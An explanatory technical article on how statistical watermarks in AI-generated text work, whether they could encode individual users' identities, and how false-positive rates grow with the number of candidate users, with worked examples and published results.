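# Embedding user identity in statistical watermarks for AI-written text: feasibility, detection cost and outside testing

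## How does a statistical text watermark work, and does it identify users today?

A statistical text watermark is a pattern that a language model's provider hides in the model's word choices. Readers cannot notice it, since every word is one the model could have produced anyway. Someone who holds the provider's secret key can count how often the words agree with the key and judge from the count whether the model generated at least part of the text. Researchers developed the main methods between 2022 and 2024. Google put a watermark into its Gemini chatbot. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI followed in 2026 because the European Union's AI Act now requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way.

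Anthropic says that its watermark identifies Claude but not the individual user. But the same method could identify an account because of how the key works each time the model produces a word.

### How a key replaces chance

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 50,000 or more. At each step, the neural network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. A separate, much simpler piece of software, the sampler, then draws a token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". "Overcast" and "grey" are both likely to come next, and "sugary" is very unlikely. An ordinary sampler uses a random number to choose the next token, which is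 why the same prompt can produce a different answer each time.

A statistical watermark works through the sampler, which picks each token. The provider combines the last few tokens with the secret key and puts the result through a hash function, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. This output, called the seed, steers the choice of the next token. Anyone who has the key can later recompute the seed at every position in the text and check whether the tokens tend to be the ones the seeds favour. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The game would look normal, but an observer who knew pi could recognise it from its list of moves.

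The context width is the number of preceding tokens that go into the seed. The three methods below can all use the same kind of seed, but the sampler uses it differently in each.

### Green lists, and a ten-token example

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) introduced the method that is easiest to follow. At each step, the sampler uses the seed to make a new random split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a fixed share of the tokens, written γ (gamma), often one half. In the simplest version, the sampler never chooses red tokens. This produces a strong watermark but bad prose, because when γ is one half, the rule would forbid "Obama" after "Barack" about half the time.

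In the practical version, the sampler adds a bonus, δ (delta), to the network's raw scores for green tokens before turning the scores into probabilities. This is equivalent to multiplying each green token's probability by e^δ (about 7.4 when δ = 2) and then rescaling all the probabilities so that they sum to one. The bonus changes the probabilities most when the model is undecided. With δ = 2, if a green token and a red token each have a 50% probability, the green one rises to 88%. If the red token has 99% and the green one 1%, the green one rises only to 7%.

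Detection is counting. Take a ten-token text, with γ at one half and a context width of one, and let the full stop of the sentence before it serve as context for the first token. The detector recomputes ten green lists and looks up each token in its own list:

| Token | The | morning | was | cold | and | grey | so | we | stayed | home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | green | red | green | green | green | green | red | green | green | green |

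Eight tokens are green, where chance alone would give five on average. The score expresses that surplus in units of ordinary random variation. For T tokens it is

z = (green tokens − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which here comes to (8 − 5)/1.58, or about 1.9. The p-value is the probability that a text written without any knowledge of the key would score at least as high. For ten tokens it is the chance of eight or more heads in ten coin tosses: 56 in 1,024, or 5.5%. About one unmarked sentence in eighteen would do as well, so the result is worth very little.

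A detector therefore needs a threshold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use z > 4 as their standard example, which corresponds to a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000. A ten-token text cannot reach this threshold, since even ten green tokens give only z = 3.2. Reaching z = 4 takes at least sixteen tokens, all green. If the green share stays at 80% as the text gets longer, the score passes 4 at 45 tokens and reaches 6 at 100 tokens, where the p-value is about one in a billion. The score rises because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to the length of the text, while random variation grows only with the square root of the length.

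The p-value alone does not give the probability that a human wrote the text, because that also depends on what share of the texts submitted to the detector are watermarked. The coin-toss arithmetic holds only if each token is an independent toss. A repeated phrase gets the same colours each time, so a repetitive human text could accumulate many green tokens by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once.

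In the designers' own test, a small open model continued about 500 news passages by 200 tokens each, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, compared with the 100 expected by chance, and 98.4% of them passed the detection threshold of z = 4. Lowering δ to 1, which influences the wording less, reduced the detection rate to 76.7%.

A wider context makes the lists harder to recover but the watermark easier to damage by editing. At a width of one, an attacker who collects enough output can tabulate which words tend to follow which and recover part of the lists. At a width of five, changing one word scrambles the lists for the next five positions, so light editing does more damage. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a width of two or three for the basic method. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that small widths also make the text more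 repetitive. It covers a variant with a width of zero, which uses one green list for the entire text.

### Aaronson's rule

The green-list bonus shifts the model's probabilities. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, had already proposed an alternative in 2022 that leaves the probabilities unchanged and replaces only the randomness used to sample from them. He outlined it in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*.

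At each step, the seed gives every candidate token i a number rᵢ between 0 and 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. The network gives the same token a probability pᵢ, and the sampler picks the token with the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ). For example, if "overcast", "grey" and "wet" have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the key gives them the numbers 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, the results are 0.31, 0.48 and 0.03, so the sampler picks "grey". With a different key or different preceding words, it might have picked "overcast".

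Over many seeds, this rule chooses each token with exactly the probability the network assigned it. The token with the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is also the one with the smallest −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ. That quantity behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate pᵢ, and among several independent events of this kind, each comes first with probability proportional to its rate. Since the probabilities sum to one, token i is chosen with probability pᵢ.

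The selected tokens tend to have high values of r, and this bias is the watermark. The detector recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)). This sum averages 1 per token in unmarked text and more in marked text. Detection requires the key and the text, but not the network's probabilities. Aaronson reported that an OpenAI engineer, Hendrik Kirchner, had built a working prototype, and that a few hundred tokens seemed enough for a reasonable signal.

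### Tournament sampling in SynthID-Text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Nature*) describes SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermarking method. It keeps Aaronson's principle but uses a different contest to select tokens, a knockout tournament among the candidates.

With three rounds, the sampler first draws eight candidates from the model's own distribution, so a likely word enters several times. The seed gives every word a score of 0 or 1 for each round, and the higher-scoring word in each pair advances. Suppose the draw pairs "overcast" with "grey", "overcast" with "wet", "grey" with "overcast", and "overcast" with "grey". In round one, "grey" and "wet" score 1 and "overcast" scores 0, so three copies of "grey" and one of "wet" advance. In round two, "wet" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, so "wet" beats one copy of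 "grey", while the other two copies are paired with each other and one advances. In round three, "grey" scores 1 and "wet" scores 0, so the sampler writes "grey", whose scores over the three rounds are 1, 0 and 1. If two words in a pair tie, the sampler chooses between them at random.

To detect the mark, software recomputes these scores for every token in the text and averages them over all tokens and rounds. The average is near one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text. Dathathri and colleagues also built a detector that learns from examples how much weight to give the evidence, and they used it for most of their experiments. As with green lists, the operator sets a threshold, and a lower one catches more marked text but also produces more false positives.

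In a single round, let G be the total probability of all the words that score 1. After two draws and one comparison, a word with probability p is chosen with probability p(2 − G) if it scores 1 and p(1 − G) if it scores 0. Averaged over seeds, G is one half and each word scores 1 half the time, so the word's average probability is still p. The tournament therefore preserves the model's distribution on average, as Aaronson's rule does, as long as each match has exactly two contestants.

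For the production-scale version, Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds and a context width of four. Done literally, 30 rounds would require about a billion draws per token, but a vectorised implementation avoids this. On one 7-billion-parameter model, the procedure added 0.57% to the time per token. They also switch the watermark off whenever the same four-token context recurs within a response, because a repeated seed would push the text in the same direction each time and can send it into loops. In a live trial on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, the share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% between marked and unmarked text, well within chance. This is good evidence that the watermark did not reduce quality, but the trial did not examine whether a mark could carry an identity.

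### Why short, factual or exact text carries little signal

All three methods work only where the model could choose more than one next word. Entropy measures this freedom, and where there is none the key cannot affect the choice. In the one-round tournament, the average score of the chosen word exceeds one half by exactly a quarter of the chance that two independent draws from the model would give different words. For two equally likely words, that chance is 50% and the average score is 0.625. For a 99-to-1 choice, it is about 2% and the average score is 0.505, so the excess over one half is about 25 times smaller. Because random variation in the average shrinks only with the square root of length, a text made up of 99-to-1 choices would have to be roughly 600 times as long as one made up of evenly split choices to give the same confidence.

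Real text mixes both kinds. Only "Mathematica" can follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", as Anthropic points out, and only "4" can follow "2 + 2 =". Code has to be exact in most places, so it carries less of a watermark than prose does, with more room in comments than in commands. When Claude proofreads an essay, only the few words it changes can carry the watermark. Lists of facts and quotations also leave little room for one. Kirchenbauer and colleagues show one failure in which the model continued a sports report with a player's remarks, almost word for word from the original article. Although the watermark was on, the text scored z = −1.13, which means it had fewer green tokens than expected by chance.

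Better models may make watermarking harder. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can narrow their choices further. The researchers' tournament method beat Aaronson's rule by the widest margin in these low-entropy conditions, but it still depends on the model having more than one plausible token to choose from.

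OpenAI's detector for its own watermark catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, according to company figures reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). Detection drops to 17% when a quarter of the words are changed. The 1% false positive rate is far higher than the 3 in 100,000 in the green-list example.

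### What Anthropic has deployed

According to Anthropic's account of 14 August 2026, Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. The key and "a few words that come before" determine each word choice. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it to the EU. It has not published the production settings (Every, *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained*, 2026), so outsiders do not know the context width, the number of tournament rounds or the detection threshold.

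Anthropic says that a watermark cannot lead back to a user or an organisation, and that nothing in the mark or its key would let anyone recover information about the user, the organisation or their chats. The key can be used only to estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote part of the text. Press reports such as Simons (2026), *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*, repeat this assurance but offer no separate evidence for it.

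By early December 2026 the mark covered nearly everything that Claude users are likely to meet. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models:

- Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2
- Opus 3, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5
- Sonnet 4.5, 4.6, 5 and 5.5
- Haiku 4.5 and 5.5

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reports that models launched in the EU since 2 August had to carry a watermark from launch, while providers had until 2 December to make older models comply. For six of Anthropic's older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5), the watermark may be unreliable when a developer changes sampling settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. Anthropic builds the watermark into the model itself, so it appears in text from any Claude product. Supported models also carry it when accessed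 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

Most people cannot test text for Claude's watermark, as Stellman (2026) noted in November in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. The detector is in private preview, open to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and to selected companies that must verify marks on their own Claude output. Others can register their interest.

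### Other providers

Google was the first to announce text watermarking for its products, in May 2024 (Google DeepMind, *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID*, 2024), and Gemini's responses have carried the mark since then. OpenAI set out its plans on 5 October 2026. Its system, textGrain, marks eligible output of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex for users in the EU, and developers anywhere can opt in (Abu-Fadel, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, 2026). Researchers will get access to the detector first, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

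More companies will probably start watermarking their text. Bergmann (2026) reports in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know* that about 190 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral AI and Cohere, have signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI content. These signatures are commitments and do not show that the companies already watermark their text.

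OpenAI's regional approach, which watermarks text only for users in one region, requires the service to decide for each request whether to apply the watermark. Its software therefore already lets the watermark depend on something about the customer, even if that is only their location.

### One key or many

Each of the three methods, as described so far, produces a zero-bit mark, which is either present or absent and carries no message. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) classes the green-list scheme as zero-bit. A multi-bit mark also carries a message, such as a date, a model version or an account number. If all customers share one key, a zero-bit mark is a shared watermark and can't reveal which customer generated the text, because the customer's identity isn't used to create it.

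The published technique does not limit a provider to one key. In the public SynthID-Text code, the operator sets the keys, as the sample in Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* shows, and each configuration needs a detector trained for it. In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended using several keys for security rather than identification. If the provider picks one of k keys at random for each response, an attacker who averages over many responses finds it much harder to work out the lists. The detector then runs k tests and tightens its threshold to allow for the extra chances of a false match. A provider that assigned the keys to customers instead of picking them at random would have an identity watermark. This is the simplest of several ways to encode a user.

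Such a key would still be only a random number containing nothing about the customer. The provider would store the link to a person in a table on its servers. Taken alone, Anthropic's remark that its key holds no user information would be compatible with this arrangement, but its broader statement that the watermark "can't be traced to a specific person, organization, or chat" is not. That broader statement describes how Anthropic has chosen to run the system. SynthID-Text would work the same way with one key or a million, so outsiders have to take the company's word unless they can test whether the watermark changes from one account to another.

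## How can a user's identity be encoded in word choices?

The simplest identity watermark gives each account its own secret key, which the sampler uses in place of the shared one. Green lists, Aaronson's rule and the tournament all work with any key, so a provider can turn any zero-bit method into an identity watermark without new mathematics.

To find the user, the detector scores the text once with each customer's key and picks the key with the best score. Suppose a 200-token text carries a green-list watermark and the candidate users are Anna, Ben and Carla. The detector counts 97 green tokens with Anna's key, 160 with Ben's and 104 with Carla's. The z-scores are −0.4, 8.5 and 0.6, so the text came from Ben's account. The wrong keys score close to zero because they produce different random splits of the vocabulary, and about half of Ben's tokens land on Anna's green lists by chance. The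 threshold for accepting a match has to rise with the number of candidate users.

The provider can compute each key when needed by hashing a master key together with the account number, so it does not have to store millions of keys. The account number then goes into the seed along with the preceding tokens, and the detector looks for the number that fits the text best. *Advancing Beyond Identification* (Yoo, Ahn and Kwak, 2023) describes two earlier designs that use the whole number this way. Message-Hash mixes the number into the seed. Cyclic-Shift shuffles the vocabulary with the ordinary seed and then rotates the shuffled list by that number of places. With green lists, Cyclic-Shift can distinguish only as many users as the vocabulary has tokens, about 32,000 for the model tested in the paper.

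These designs are accurate because every token provides evidence about the whole account number. Their drawback is that the detector must score every possible number.

### How long an account number has to be

A multi-bit watermark carries the account number in binary, as a series of bits that are each 0 or 1. A series of b bits can represent 2^b different accounts, so ten bits are enough for 1,024 accounts, twenty for about a million and thirty for about a billion. Doubling the number of accounts takes one more bit.

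This assumes that the provider numbers its accounts. Spelling out usernames would take more bits. Yoo and colleagues estimate that a five-character name needs 35 bits, at about seven per character.

### Position allocation: tokens vote on each digit

Yoo and colleagues avoid the search through all possible numbers by making each token carry only one digit. At each step of their method, called position allocation, the seed determines a position in the account number, such as the third digit, and splits the vocabulary into two lists, one for 0 and one for 1. The sampler looks up the customer's digit at that position and adds the bonus δ to the matching list. The detector recomputes the position and the lists for every token in the text. Each token counts as a vote for its list's digit at that position, and the majority decides each digit.

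Take a service with 16 customers, whose numbers fit into four bits. Customer 11, or 1011 in binary, generates a text of 20 tokens, and the detector finds these votes:

| | First digit | Second digit | Third digit | Fourth digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Votes for 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Votes for 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Reading | 1 | 0 | 1 | **0** |

The detector reads 1010, which is customer 10. This is a false accusation, but no one could tell from the tally, because 16 of the 20 tokens agree with the wrong number and only 15 with the right one.

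The fourth digit was the most likely to be read wrongly because it received only three votes. If each vote is right 80% of the time, a majority of three votes is wrong about 10% of the time and a majority of seven about 3%. Longer texts help, but the votes can still be unevenly spread. *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to common words. The main tests of position allocation used a context width of one, so every token that follows "the" votes on the same digit. "The" makes up 3.4% of the tokens in a large collection of web text, while an even split among 32 digits would give each digit only 3.1% of the votes. Other words vote on that digit too, so some digits get very few votes or none, and the detector can only guess them.

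In their experiments, Yoo and colleagues used four lists instead of two, so that each vote covered two bits. They had LLaMA-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, continue news articles by 250 tokens with δ = 2, and averaged the results over more than 500 texts for each setting. The detector read 98.6% of the bits correctly for 8-bit numbers, 95.1% for 16-bit numbers and 87.1% for 32-bit numbers.

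These per-bit accuracies overstate how often the method identifies the right user, because one wrong bit points to a different account. Even with 8-bit numbers, 7.1% of the texts had at least one error. At 32 bits, an accuracy of 87.1% per bit would leave only about 1% of the numbers fully correct if errors were independent. The real figure is higher because errors tend to cluster in the same texts, but Qu and colleagues still measured only 8.4% for 32-bit numbers in 200-token texts.

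A detector can also return a shortlist of possible user numbers. Yoo and colleagues' detector changed the least certain digits to produce a list of the 16 most likely numbers. The list omitted the correct 8-bit number in only 2.4% of cases. For a service with 256 accounts, however, it would include one customer in sixteen.

The length of the number does not affect the quality of the text, because the sampler always favours one list by the same amount. But the lists are random, so the favoured one may contain none of the words that fit best. *WaterMod*, by Park, Park and colleagues, instead ranks the words by probability and assigns them to the lists in turn, so that each list gets some likely words. Its detector must therefore rerun the language model to recover the ranking, whereas the detector for ordinary position allocation needs only the key and the text.

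### Repairing misread digits

An error-correcting code adds check digits to a number so that a reader can find and fix mistakes. For customer 11's number, 1011, three check digits are enough. Each is chosen to make a sum even:

- the first check digit is 0, because digits one, two and four add up to 2
- the second is 1, because digits one, three and four add up to 3
- the third is 0, because digits two, three and four add up to 2

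The sampler now writes 1011010 into the text. Suppose the detector misreads the fourth digit again and gets 1010010. All three sums, including their check digits, are odd. Only the fourth digit is in all three sums, so it must be the wrong one. The detector changes it back to 1 and identifies customer 11.

This code, called a Hamming code, repairs any single error, including one in a check digit. With two errors, the repair always produces another customer's number. Adding check digits also makes each digit more likely to be misread, because seven digits now share the 20 tokens and each gets fewer than three votes on average.

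Qu and colleagues apply the same principle to groups of bits. They cut a 20-bit account number into four five-bit segments, each with a value from 0 to 31. A Reed–Solomon code treats the four values as points on a curve and adds two more points from the same curve. If the detector misreads one of the six points, the other five still lie on the original curve. No other curve of that kind passes through five of the six, so the detector can find the original and correct the error. A misread segment counts as one error however many of its bits are wrong, which suits text watermarks because their errors often fall within one or two segments.

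Each token carries one whole segment. The preceding token determines which one, and the segment's value goes into the seed for the green list. This applies the one-key-per-user design to each segment, with 32 possible values in place of users. For each segment, the detector tries all 32 values and keeps the one that gives the most green tokens. It then uses the code to correct errors in the recovered segments. Qu and colleagues assign words to segments according to how common they are in ordinary text, so that no segment gets too few tokens.

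In tests of the method, LLaMA-2-7B continued Wikipedia passages by up to 200 tokens. The table gives the share of texts from which each detector recovered the entire number without error.

| Message length | 12 bits | 16 bits | 20 bits | 24 bits | 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 4,096 | 65,536 | 1.05 million | 16.8 million | 4.3 billion |
| Segments with error correction | 98.8% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.0% |
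| Position allocation | 86.4% | 73.6% | 49.2% | 30.4% | 8.4% |
| Whole number in the seed (Message-Hash) | 99.6% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 97.2% | not run |

The whole-number design was slightly more accurate at every length the researchers tried, but they did not run it at 32 bits because the search would have taken too long. Using segments lowers accuracy by one or two percentage points but makes the search manageable.

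All these rates come from favourable conditions. Qu and colleagues set δ to 6, which multiplies the probability of each green token by about 400 before rescaling, compared with about 7 for δ = 2. When a green and a red token would otherwise be equally likely, the model almost always picks the green one. Twenty-five participants still rated marked and unmarked texts about equally, at 3.84 and 3.82 out of 5. A provider that used a weaker watermark should expect lower recovery rates.

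The code was most useful after editing. When the researchers replaced letters with look-alike characters, they recovered 86.4% of the numbers with the code and 73.6% without it. After automatic paraphrasing, the code raised recovery by 18 percentage points, to 80%. Adding more check segments did not help. With eight segments instead of six, the code can repair two errors in a 20-bit number, but recovery from unedited text fell from 97.6% to 95.6% because each segment had fewer tokens.

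Qu and colleagues also derived a guarantee that, for 20 bits in 200 tokens, the detector can withstand 17 insertions, deletions or replacements on average, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of error. This guarantee covers only watermarked text. A decoder that accepts any number it can repair may turn the noise in human writing into a valid account number, a weakness that *Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking* (2026) identifies in earlier designs.

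### Keeping the average word probabilities unchanged

Position allocation and the segment method of Qu and colleagues both make some words more likely than they are under the model's own probabilities. A provider can avoid this by giving each user a separate key and using Aaronson's rule or SynthID-Text as the underlying method, since both preserve the model's probabilities on average.

Position allocation also works with Aaronson's rule. Yoo and colleagues suggest keeping each token's random number r when the customer's digit is 0 and replacing it with 1 − r when the digit is 1. Since 1 − r is just as random as r, each token's average probability stays the same, but the chosen tokens tend to have a high r when the digit is 0 and a low r when it is 1.

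This still puts only one bit in each token. In ArcMark, by Gilani, Vithana and colleagues (2026), every token carries evidence about the whole account number. At each step, the key and the three preceding tokens determine a random arrangement of the vocabulary around a circle, a random rotation, and a random multiplier for each digit of the account number.

Suppose the circle has 16 points, numbered 0 to 15, and the multipliers for a four-bit number are 5, 2, 7 and 9. For customer 11 (1011), the sampler adds the multipliers where the digit is 1, which gives 5 + 7 + 9 = 21. Counting past 15 starts again at 0, so the result is point 5. For customer 10 (1010), the sum is 12. The two customers' numbers differ in only one digit, but their points are far apart, and new multipliers at the next token will separate them again.

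The sampler then applies the rotation to get a target on the circle and favours words close to it. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and lie on opposite sides, each is chosen when the target falls in its half. If "grey" has a probability of 75%, it is chosen when the target falls in the three quarters of the circle nearest to it. The rotation makes every target equally likely, so each word keeps its original probability on average. With thousands of words, the sampler has to solve an optimisation problem called optimal transport to divide the circle so that the chosen words are as close to their targets as possible.

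To read the account number, the detector finds each token's place on the circle and undoes the rotation, which gives a rough estimate of the original point. It then calculates the points each possible number would have produced and picks the number with the smallest total distance from the estimates. Tokens don't vote on separate digits, so no digit can be short of votes. But the detector must compare every possible number, as it does with one key per user.

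Gilani and colleagues tested 16-bit numbers, enough for 65,536 accounts, in 1,000 trials in which open models continued news texts. On Llama3-8B, the detector recovered the complete number from 59.8% of texts at 50 tokens, 90.3% at 100 and 97.0% at 200. The rates for Qwen3-8B were lower, at 80.5% for 100 tokens and 91.6% for 200. BiMark, an earlier method that puts one bit in each token and also aims to preserve the model's token probabilities, reached 85.6% on Llama3-8B and 73.7% on Qwen3-8B at 200 tokens.

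ArcMark had little effect on text quality. On Qwen3-8B, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, was 4.14 at 200 tokens with and without ArcMark. Scores on question-answering and coding tasks differed by no more than the experiments' margin of error.

Gilani and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model where every choice is between two equally likely tokens, ArcMark carries as much information as any method that preserves the probabilities can. They tested ArcMark against BiMark and position allocation, but not against the simplest design, which is Aaronson's rule with a separate key for each user. A provider would want that comparison because the simplest design would also preserve the probabilities and would need the same kind of search. Without it, it is unclear how much ArcMark gains over that design.

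Two other designs are meant for longer numbers. *MC²Mark* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly perfect accuracy for short messages and a lead of almost 30% over the next best method for long ones. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) spreads several bits over each token and adds an error-correcting code that takes account of how clear each reading was. In the example with customer 11, such a code would give more weight to the first digit, with its six votes to one, than to the fourth, with two to one. WeaveMark recovered complete 32-bit numbers from 89.8% of 200-token texts, compared with 20.8% for BiMark. That is close to the 94.0% that Qu and colleagues reached with their strong bonus, and WeaveMark does not change the average probabilities.

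### Turning the tournament into a multi-bit watermark

Claude and Gemini both use SynthID-Text, so the closest published designs to an identity watermark for those services are ones that build on its tournament. HiMark (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is one. As in position allocation, the key and the preceding tokens (two in HiMark) determine which digit of the account number the next token will carry. The sampler then draws 2,048 candidates from the model's distribution and pairs them off. The customer's digit decides which score wins each pair, so when the digit is 0, words that score 0 advance instead of words that score 1.

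Reversing the scores in this way would not change the model's probabilities on average, because each word is equally likely to score 0 or 1. A provider could then run the tournament to a single winner, but HiMark stops after six rounds and filters the 32 remaining candidates. Each word has eleven scores, one per layer, and the sampler counts how many match the customer's digit. It keeps the ten best candidates, drops any with fewer than five matches, and chooses among the rest according to the model's original scores. The filter strengthens the signal, but HiMark does not preserve the model's probabilities because the filter excludes words the model might have chosen.

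The detector recomputes the eleven scores for every token in the text. A token with eight ones and three zeros is a vote for 1 with a weight of five, the difference between the two counts. A token with six ones and five zeros is also a vote for 1, but with a weight of one. For each digit, the detector adds up the weights for 1 and for 0 and picks the value with the larger total.

Zhu and colleagues tested HiMark with Llama-3.1-8B on prompts from web text, averaging over 1,000 samples. HiMark's accuracy for 32-bit numbers was 81.9% at 50 tokens, 90.2% at 100, 95.6% at 200 and 97.3% at 300. At 200 tokens, position allocation reached 78.2% with a fairly weak bonus of 1.5, and BiMark reached 89.7%.

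These figures are not comparable with the recovery rates for ArcMark or WeaveMark, because they appear to count individual bits. When Zhu and colleagues used the wrong key to read marked texts, accuracy was 50.6%, about what guessing each bit would give. Guessing a complete 8-bit number would succeed only 0.4% of the time. If errors were independent, 97.3% accuracy per bit would mean reading the whole 32-bit number correctly in about 42% of 300-token texts, and 95.6% would mean about 23% at 200 tokens. Both shares would be higher if errors clustered. HiMark has no error-correcting code, and adding one would be the obvious way to raise these shares.

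### How the designs compare

| Design | Users it can tell apart | Effect on the text | How the detector finds the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key per user | No fixed limit | Same as the underlying zero-bit method | Scores the text with every user's key |
| Position allocation (Yoo and colleagues) | 4.3 billion with 32 bits, but rarely without error | Favours one list of words | Counts votes for each digit |
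| Segments with error correction (Qu and colleagues) | 4.3 billion with 32 bits | Favours one list of words, strongly in the tests | Tries every value of each segment, then repairs errors |
| ArcMark (Gilani and colleagues) | 65,536 with 16 bits; tests went up to 32 bits | Average probabilities unchanged | Compares the text with every possible number |
| HiMark (Zhu and colleagues) | 4.3 billion with 32 bits, but often with errors | Excludes some candidate words | Counts weighted votes for each digit |

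The accuracy figures behind this table come from different models, prompts and watermark strengths, so small differences between papers mean little. Most of the experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that continued news articles, web pages or encyclopedia entries. A chatbot answering questions probably has less freedom in choosing words. Yoo and colleagues found signs of this. For 8-bit numbers in 250 tokens, bit accuracy fell from 98.6% with the basic LLaMA-2-7B to 92.2% with the chat-tuned version. Accuracy was also lower on a question-answering task, where the model usually began by restating the question. The 70-billion-parameter model did consistently worse than the smaller ones.

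HiMark lost much less accuracy when Zhu and colleagues switched to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions. For 8-bit numbers embedded in 200 tokens, bit accuracy was 99.4%, compared with 99.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. But Qwen was still continuing web text, which leaves more room for a watermark than a direct answer to a factual question.

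## How do false positives grow with the number of candidate users?

Designers of identity watermarks mostly measure accuracy on text that they know to be marked. A provider with a text of unknown origin must first decide whether it carries a mark at all. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, distinguish three errors:

- a false positive, where the detector flags text that carries no watermark
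- a false negative, where it misses a watermark
- a false accusation, where it rightly finds a watermark but names the wrong user

A detector makes a false positive when it names Ben for an essay that a student wrote by hand, and a false accusation when it names Ben for an essay that Anna's account generated. The two errors have different causes, and a provider has to control them separately.

### Every key is another chance to match

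Let p be the per-user false match rate, the chance that an unmarked text passes the threshold with one given user's key. The text fails to match that key with probability 1 − p. If the keys are independent, it fails to match all M of them with probability (1 − p)^M. The global false positive rate, the chance that it matches at least one user, is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^M.

At a per-user false positive rate of p = 1%, a service with 16 users would wrongly match about 15% of unmarked texts to at least one user. With 1,000 users, it would wrongly match 99.996% of them, and a typical text would match about ten users.

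When Mp is small, the formula gives a global false-positive rate of almost exactly Mp. If p is one in a billion and the service has a million users, the rate is about 0.1%.

The common green-list threshold of z > 4 has a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, which is strict for a single shared key. With 1,000 user keys it would flag 3% of unmarked texts, and with 22,000 it would flag half of them. To avoid this, the provider divides the global rate it is willing to accept by the number of users and uses the result as p. Statisticians call this a Bonferroni correction. For a global rate of one in a million, it gives the following thresholds (the z-scores assume that scores follow a normal curve):

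| Candidate users | Required p | Required z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 6.0 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹² | 7.0 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻¹⁵ | 7.9 |

The probabilities shrink enormously while the z-scores rise slowly, so the stricter threshold demands more text, but not a thousand times more.

Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, measured the effect on a 7-billion-parameter chat model using Aaronson's rule and one key per user. Their detector compared the best score over all the keys with a threshold. The false positive rate was 17.8% with 20 keys, 26.0% with 200 and 29.5% with 2,000. It grew more slowly than the formula would suggest for a fixed p because Fu and Russell chose the threshold by a search on separate texts instead of holding p constant. All these rates are far too high to justify accusing anyone. Their remedy is to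 add a separate general mark to the same text and use it to determine whether a model was involved.

### Does a strict threshold prevent false accusations?

With one key per user, limiting the global false positive rate also largely limits how often the detector names the wrong user. If a text comes from Ben's account, Anna's key gives it the same kind of random score as it would give human writing. The detector would name Anna only if her score passed the threshold by chance and also beat Ben's, which is less likely than a global false positive.

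Fernandez and colleagues simulated 1,000 users with 100 marked texts each, and added users without texts to test larger scales. The detector never attributed a flagged text to the wrong user, but it missed many marked texts. With 100,000 candidates and a global false positive rate of one in a million, it identified the right user for only about half of the texts, which averaged 149 tokens.

A design that reads the account number digit by digit lacks this protection, so the detector could mistake customer 11 for customer 10. A longer text could easily contain enough votes overall to prove that a watermark is present, but too few votes on one digit for the detector to read it correctly. A provider using such a design needs one test for the presence of the watermark and another for how reliably the detector has read each digit.

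### What changes when scores are correlated

The formula assumes that the keys' scores are independent. If they are correlated, the exact global rate is different, but Mp remains an upper limit, because the chance that at least one key matches can't exceed the sum of the keys' separate chances. Mp also remains the average number of users who match an unmarked text, though correlation affects how those matches are spread across texts.

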